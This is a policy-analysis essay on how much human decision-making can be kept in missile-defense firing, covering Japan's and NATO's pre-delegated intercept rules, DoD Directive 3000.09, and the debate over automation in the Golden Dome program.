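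Under those rules, a unit that arrived only in a crisis would have held its authority in one region and for a limited time. That useful limit would be hard to reproduce in space, because interceptors in orbit pass over North Korea every day. To defend against a surprise attack, their operators would need permission to intercept at all times, including on days when North Korea launched a satellite.

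A President could instead allow immediate firing only during a crisis. That would greatly reduce the risk of shooting at a harmless rocket in peacetime but give up most of the protection against a surprise attack, because nobody could grant permission in the minute or two available.

### Japan's advance orders and NATO's agreed rules

Japan faces missiles that arrive about ten minutes after launch, and its Self-Defense Forces Act provides two ways to authorize an intercept. Under Article 82-3, if the defense minister believes a missile may be coming, the minister can, with the prime minister's approval, order the armed forces to destroy it. If there might not be time to get that approval, the minister can issue the order in advance, under emergency procedures the prime minister has already approved. An advance order has to state how long it will last.

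The Japanese government first issued such an order in March 2009, before a North Korean rocket launch. In August 2016 it began renewing the order every three months instead of waiting for signs of each launch. A minister must still reconsider the order regularly because it expires, but a routine renewal is a weaker check than a fresh decision.

The law also simplifies the crew's decision. It covers ballistic missiles and any other falling object, except aircraft, that could seriously harm people or property in Japan. The order applies to both attacks and failed satellite launches, so a crew doesn't have to work out which one it is facing. It must still determine that the object is heading for Japan and isn't an aircraft. American Patriot crews twice mistook aircraft for missiles in 2003.

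NATO has a harder problem because its governing council, which now has 32 members, decides by consensus. A missile with a range of 3,000 km lands about 15 minutes after its engines stop, so the members couldn't meet, debate and agree in time. At their 2012 summit in Chicago, NATO's leaders promised full political control over missile defense but, citing the short flight times, approved command rules in advance.

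Those rules also have to account for the consequences of an intercept, because debris from a missile aimed at one member could fall on another. The members can negotiate about that risk in peacetime, but a commander with a few minutes to decide can only apply what they agreed.

Japan and NATO both keep political control by exercising it early. Japan's leaders can renew or withdraw the order as a particular crisis develops. NATO's members have to agree on rules that will suit future crises, and changing those rules quickly would require another consensus.

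### What Directive 3000.09 permits

Directive 3000.09 covers what a weapon may do by itself, not which commander may order it to fire. Under its definition, which Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on, with no more input from an operator. The 2023 version removed the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference.

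*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of a Department of Defense directive, requires most new autonomous weapons to pass a special review. Three senior officials have to approve the weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the military fields it. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel who said in 2021 that it did.

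Some defensive weapons don't need this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack objects and equipment rather than people, and that provide "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks on installations, vehicles, ships or aircraft with people in them. The 2023 version added that the weapon can be away from the installation it defends, as long as a network connects them.

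Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt, provided they have no autonomous mode. Applying the wording to missile defense gives these results:

| System | Type | Special review for a new system? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending an air base | Supervised autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a city | Supervised autonomous | Unclear |
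| GMD, with crews releasing interceptors | Semi-autonomous | No |
| GMD with an added automatic mode | Autonomous | Probably yes |
| Orbiting interceptors, a person approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Orbiting interceptors that fire automatically | Autonomous | Probably yes |

Patriot fits the exemption well when it protects a base. The added wording about networks also suits a battery defending a base from a distance. Defending a city is a less certain case because a city isn't obviously an "installation", though it may contain several.

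GMD doesn't need the exemption for time-critical attacks, because people release its interceptors. The kill vehicle chooses an object from the threat cloud by itself, but the cloud can count as a group of targets that the crew has selected. An automatic mode would be hard to justify under the exemption, which covers local defense, because GMD defends a whole continent.

The same difficulty applies to interceptors in orbit that fire automatically. The wording about networks might help, since the interceptors would be far from whatever they were defending. But a boost-phase interceptor may have to launch before anyone knows where the missile is going, so nobody could say which installation it was protecting. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the system's general purpose is enough, because the exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, but the phrase "local defense" would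 still be an obstacle.

The review also applies to weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a network that let operators choose the level of automation would probably need approval even if its crews never chose the highest setting.

Needing a review would not make an automatic constellation illegal, because the officials could approve it. Systems exempt from review still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense also requires controls that clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, which should prevent the kind of confusion that Hawley blamed for the F/A-18 shootdown.

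The 2023 text appears to be still in force in December 2026, although the White House ordered an update. In July, Just Security reported continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Congress may also write some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and require that operators have ways to intervene, stop an engagement or take manual control.

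The draft would also require records of how weapons select targets and a central collection of failures and near misses. These records could fill part of the gap in the combat evidence. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include protections in the same bill, which had not yet become law.

One part of the Senate draft would outright ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban wouldn't affect today's American interceptors, because they carry no nuclear warheads. It would have applied to the Safeguard system of the 1970s, whose interceptors were nuclear.

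### Is pre-delegation automation by another name?

Critics can argue that a person who receives authority in advance, with detailed rules for using it, only slows down an automatic process. Suppose the rule is to fire at any missile predicted to land in the United States. A computer predicts the impact point, the display turns red, and an officer presses a button. On this view, the President made the real decision months earlier, without seeing this missile. The National Research Council accepted much of this description for the boost phase, where it expected a computer program to make most of the decision.

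A computer will fire when it finds every criterion satisfied, but an officer can refuse, because the officer may know about a faulty radar or an announced satellite launch. Rules written in advance can't cover every such case. The U.S. Army advises that subordinate commanders should be free to adapt, which suggests that it wants them to use judgment as well as follow a checklist.

This reply is convincing only if the officer has time to check the computer's conclusion, other evidence to check it against, and real freedom to say no. A GMD commander with several minutes and a separate intelligence report could have all three. The critics are mostly right about an unwarned Patriot crew with 10 seconds, which has the legal power to refuse but little basis for using it.

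The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had the authority to decide for itself and apparently had a minute to do so, but its training discouraged it from using that time.

Trainers could measure how much judgment a crew exercises by including simulated tracks that meet every firing criterion but that other evidence shows are harmless. If the crew fires at all of them, its approval adds no safeguard beyond the criteria.

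Refusing to delegate can also reduce human control. A Patriot crew cued by another sensor has about 35 seconds to decide. If getting permission from headquarters took 30 of them, the crew would have 5 left to examine the track, and the officer at headquarters would know less about the track than the crew did. A crew that already had permission could use all 35 seconds to judge the target.

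## Officials and engineers on whether Golden Dome can keep a human decision

Golden Dome is the American plan to connect existing missile defenses with new ones, including boost-phase interceptors in orbit, through a shared command-and-control network. President Trump ordered it on January 27, 2025. GMD, THAAD and Patriot each have their own crews and firing procedures. Officials and engineers disagree about how much human control can remain once one network coordinates these systems. Americans had a similar argument in the 1980s about a missile defense system the country never built.

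### The argument in the 1980s

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The following year the Department of Defense set up an organization to run the research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former congressional research agency.

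In April 1984 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations held a hearing called *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons*, and that year senators and administration officials argued over whether such a defense would remove the President from the decision to fire. A President can delegate that authority to a general, as later happened with GMD, so a human could still have made the decision without the President, but whether anyone would have time to make it was a harder question.

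The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) identified four decisions that designers were considering leaving to people:

| Decision | What a person could do |
|---|---|
| Put the system on alert | Decide over minutes or hours, using intelligence from outside the system |
| Release weapons | Permit firing in general, but not approve each orbital interceptor |
| Switch to backup software | Act only on an obvious fault, such as interceptors flying the wrong way |
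| Choose tactics for the terminal phase | Pick from a prepared list after seeing how the earlier phases went |

The office concluded in 1988 that the system would probably run almost completely automatically once it was on alert. Commanders might have to release hundreds or thousands of orbital interceptors within minutes, far too many to approve one by one. But the first three stages of the battle would last 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for a commander to study the results and choose how to fight the last stage.

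The office also gave an example of a firing rule. If three or more intercontinental missiles rose within a minute, computers would launch interceptors as soon as sensors detected a fourth. Such a rule prevents most false alarms from harmless rockets. If 300 rockets a year lift off around the world at random times, two will launch within the same minute about once every six years, and four almost never will. A software fault that produced several false detections at once could still trigger the rule.

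The disadvantage is that an attacker could fire three missiles without triggering the rule. That mattered little against the Soviet Union, which would probably have fired hundreds, but North Korea might fire only one. A defense against small attacks has to respond to a single launch, so it can't use the number of missiles as evidence that an attack is real.

Some critics told the office that no weapon's software had ever worked correctly the first time it was used in battle. That is a reason to want human supervision, but the office doubted that supervisors could help much, because they would rarely understand a fault in time to correct it, and the displays and communications they needed would make the software more complicated.

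### Golden Dome in late 2026

In September 2026, General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, gave the first public details of how the Pentagon would carry out Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he described two stages. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing defenses to stop attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks meant to kill American leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons.

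The design is still mostly secret. Todd Harrison, a defense analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, says in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) that "there is no architecture", at least not a public one. Guetlein has put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

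Twelve companies have passed the first round of a competition to build the orbital interceptors. That round involved ground tests. In the next round, starting in 2027, they will have to fly an interceptor to a chosen point in space, and the Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds. Reaching a point in space is much easier than hitting a missile, and the test won't show whether a person could approve the shot in time.

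Funding for later work is uncertain. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported that the program had committed 90 percent of its current funding by August. Guetlein warned that month that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritized its funding, according to Novelly's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026). In September, the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide the $18 billion Trump had requested for the program in a special budget bill.

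Guetlein's first priority has been command and control, ahead of connecting the interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The program's 2026 trials tested some of the command and control software. Officials' statements about human control describe what they intend to build, and no public test has shown how well it would work.

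### Porter's case for full autonomy

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in August 2025 that Golden Dome would have no person in or on the loop. She argued that it needs "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control". She was speaking at an event hosted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defense and published the transcript as *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*.

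Porter's main argument is that Golden Dome would have to match many interceptors to many missiles from many places, because Trump's order called for a defense against major powers as well as small ones. She mocked planners who assume an enemy will launch one or two missiles and leave 20 minutes for each, though she agreed that a person would have plenty of time in that case. She therefore accepts that the length of a midcourse engagement doesn't by itself require a machine to decide.

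The numbers don't require it for today's GMD either, because the crew would run out of interceptors before it ran out of time to decide. If the United States built enough interceptors to engage 500 warheads in 15 minutes, a single commander would have less than two seconds for each and would have to approve intercepts in groups. But the first stage of Golden Dome is meant to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on leaders, and Scoles reports that even thousands of orbital interceptors would not be built to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. Porter spoke a year before Guetlein described those priorities, so her argument applies better to the goals of Trump's order than to the system planned for 2028.

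Porter also expects the enemy to jam communications and feed false data to sensors. No command center would have a reliable picture of the whole battle, so each part of the defense would need to operate on its own. This is a good argument against requiring approval from a distant headquarters, but it doesn't rule out local approval. GMD has a crew on the same base as most of its interceptors, and a Patriot crew is beside its launchers.

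Orbital interceptors have no crew nearby, so a jammed link would leave only the onboard computer in control. Designers would have to decide in advance whether an interceptor that loses contact should hold fire or follow a preset rule. False data complicates that choice, because an isolated computer has fewer ways to detect a fake track.

Hypersonic gliders maneuver on their way to the target. An interceptor in flight receives updates on the glider's position and then has to find it with its own sensor. Porter said the sensor must find the glider within about seven seconds of the last update, and concluded that people have no role in defending against such weapons in the Pacific.

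But those seven seconds come after the interceptor has launched. A glider moving at 3 km/s covers 21 km in that time, so the interceptor does need to search by itself. A GMD kill vehicle also finds its target by itself, but people still decide whether to launch it. How long people have to decide whether to launch against a glider depends mainly on when sensors start to track it.

Suppose the glider is heading for a battery whose interceptors average 1.5 km/s and have to hit it 100 km away, and the system needs 10 seconds to react. If a radar first detects the glider at 400 km, the same formula used for Patriot gives

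W = 300/3 − 100/1.5 − 10 = 23 seconds

If satellites provide a good enough track from 1,500 km, the window is six and a half minutes. These inputs are guesses, and the longer figure is optimistic because the glider could turn after the crew has approved the shot. Still, a crew might have 23 seconds or several minutes, and Porter's seven-second figure isn't enough to tell which.

Speakers at another event, summarized by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, said that hypersonic and cruise missiles shrink the time available for a decision "below human reaction speed". That may be true of a battery that detects a missile very late, but as a general claim it leaves out, as Porter's does, how early the defender starts tracking.

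### Guetlein's adjustable control

Guetlein described a less absolute plan on September 14, 2026. In peacetime, he said, control can be "100% human-in-the-loop", with increasing automation as the threat accelerates. He and Porter seem to expect much the same thing in a large attack, but Guetlein would keep people in control until then. The quotations come from *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026).

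The plan resembles the alert decision that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1988, in which people would also have decided in advance how much to leave to the computers. Guetlein's version seems to allow intermediate levels of automation, and the Pentagon could choose a different level for each layer. In a crisis, for example, orbital interceptors could fire automatically while a GMD crew still approved every engagement.

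This plan conflicts with the program's first priority. A surprise attack on American leaders would probably come while the system was still on its peacetime setting, which requires a person to approve every shot. By the American Physical Society's estimates, a constellation just large enough to stop ten Hwasong-18s with no decision time could stop only about four if a person took 30 seconds to decide. The Pentagon would have to pay for a larger constellation, accept a weak boost-phase defense in peacetime, or let the interceptors fire automatically all the time.

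An attack on leaders could also kill the people who hold weapons release authority. That is a reason to delegate the authority to several commanders in different places, but not necessarily to a computer, since a commander at another base could still approve a midcourse shot.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and agree that people couldn't approve each shot in a large attack. They object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. Someone has to decide when the threat has accelerated, which targets the system may then engage by itself, and what it should do about a track that could be a launch or debris. An enemy that learned what moves the slider could also exploit it, for instance by staging a false alarm to push the system into automatic firing, or by avoiding any warning signs before a real attack.

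They give an example in which time wasn't the problem. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but couldn't establish what they were doing, and nobody had the authority to act. Faster software would not have given anyone that authority. Drones are much slower than ballistic missiles, but a missile defense crew could have the same problem if its rules didn't cover an ambiguous launch.

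Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's civil defense service as a model. Its computers can send a warning within seconds of a radar detection because people wrote and rehearsed the rules beforehand. The comparison is useful, but rules for firing need stricter evidence than rules for warning, because a mistaken warning sends people to shelters for no reason, while a mistaken interception could destroy another country's rocket.

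They also found no contract award for writing, modeling or testing the rules that connect sensors to interceptors. The government has paid for plenty of hardware, and its command software worked in the 2026 trials. It isn't public whether anyone has written rules for changing the level of automation.

A workable rule would at least name who can raise the level, specify which layers it affects and set an expiry date, as Japan does with its advance intercept orders. If software could raise the level by itself, the peacetime promise of human control would mean little, because the computer would end that control at the first sign of an attack.

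### Dividing shots among the layers

The best argument for automating the whole system is that its layers share the same targets. In a large attack, several orbital interceptors might be able to reach each missile. The defense has to choose which of them to fire and which missiles to leave for GMD or THAAD, and it has to identify decoys. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that this has to happen within seconds.

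People can't match missiles to defenses themselves. If any of four defenses could engage each of ten missiles, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible plans. A computer can compare them and revise the best one after every hit or miss. If a person in one layer is slow to approve a shot, the plan for the other layers may also fail.

However, the layers don't all have to act at once. The last useful boost-phase intercept of a Hwasong-15 comes less than five minutes after launch, while the first GMD firing solution in the Boston example comes at minute 6. By then a GMD commander could know which missiles had survived. If orbital interceptors stopped seven out of ten missiles, and the commander fired four GMD interceptors at each remaining one, the commander would need 12 instead of 40. Waiting for that result would not delay the GMD launch, provided sensors could report it promptly.

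The layers affect each other when the computer passes up a boost-phase shot because its plan leaves the target to GMD. If the GMD crew then refuses or takes too long, the missile may get through. The software could allow for this by adding time for approval to every GMD engagement. Two minutes, for example, would still leave 13 minutes of a 15-minute window. The same delay in the boost phase would make nearly every intercept of a solid-fuel missile impossible.

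Each argument for automation is therefore stronger in some layers than in others:

| Argument | Interceptors in orbit, boost phase | GMD | THAAD and Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time for each missile | Strong against solid-fuel missiles | Weak | Strong for a Patriot crew without warning |
| Too many missiles | Strong | Weak with 44 interceptors | Strong in a large salvo |
| Jammed communications | Strong | Weaker, with a crew on the base | Weaker, with a crew at the battery |
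| Shots need dividing among layers | Strong | Supports automatic planning | Supports automatic planning |

Porter's conclusion covers the whole network, but much of the support for it comes from the cases of orbital defense and very large attacks. Even if the software has to plan every shot, a GMD commander can still approve or reject the plan.

How much control that approval gives the commander depends on what the software shows. If it presents a single plan with five seconds to accept, the commander has very little control. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that when software acts at this speed, people have only the control they wrote into its rules before the crisis. It adds that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the software that divides resources among users. It proposes that such systems record what their sensors showed, which options they considered and which version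 of the software was running. Those records would help investigators explain a bad decision afterward. To help a commander during an attack, the system would have to display the main alternatives clearly enough to understand quickly.

### What a mistake would cost

In *The "Golden Dome"*, Frederick Lamb warns that having so little time to decide makes a boost-phase defense more likely to fire by mistake. He estimates that after the first firing solution, the defense would usually need at least 30 more seconds to tell whether a solid-fuel rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack path. His warning depends on boost-phase timing, so it is a weak argument against GMD.

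Even a very accurate classifier could make most of its shots at harmless rockets, because they are much more common than attacks. Suppose again that 300 rockets launch each year and that the software wrongly classifies one in 1,000 as an attack. It would fire by mistake about 30 times in a century, while there might be one real attack or none. These numbers are invented, and the operators could reduce the errors by excluding friendly launch sites and checking announced launches.

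The earlier rule for minimizing expected deaths can show how sure the defender should be before firing. Suppose a warhead would kill 100,000 people and the interceptor works half the time, so a shot at a real missile saves 50,000 on average. If a mistaken shot would only destroy an empty rocket, the defender should fire even when an attack is very unlikely. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the mistake starts a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, its expected cost is 10,000 deaths. The defender should then fire only if the probability of an attack is above

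10,000 / (50,000 + 10,000) = 17 percent

If the chance of starting a war is 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises to 67 percent.

This complicates Guetlein's plan. In a crisis, human judgment is slower relative to the threat and any given launch is more likely to be an attack, which favors firing sooner. But another nuclear power is also more likely to treat a mistaken shot as the start of a war, which favors waiting and can make human judgment more valuable.

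Mistaken shots also use up interceptors. Harrison estimated how many interceptors a constellation would need to keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. With only two in reach, a mistaken shot leaves one for a real missile from the same area, and a second mistake leaves none until other satellites arrive. The gap in the constellation keeps circling the Earth until the military launches a replacement.

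If a person takes too long to approve a boost-phase shot, a real missile may get through that defense, although GMD would still have a chance to stop it. The worse GMD performs against decoys, the more a defender risks by waiting. If an orbital interceptor works half the time and a salvo of four GMD interceptors works 96 percent of the time, the missile has a 2 percent chance of getting past both defenses, or 4 percent without the boost-phase shot. If decoys reduce GMD's chance of success to 50 percent, those figures rise to 25 and 50 percent.
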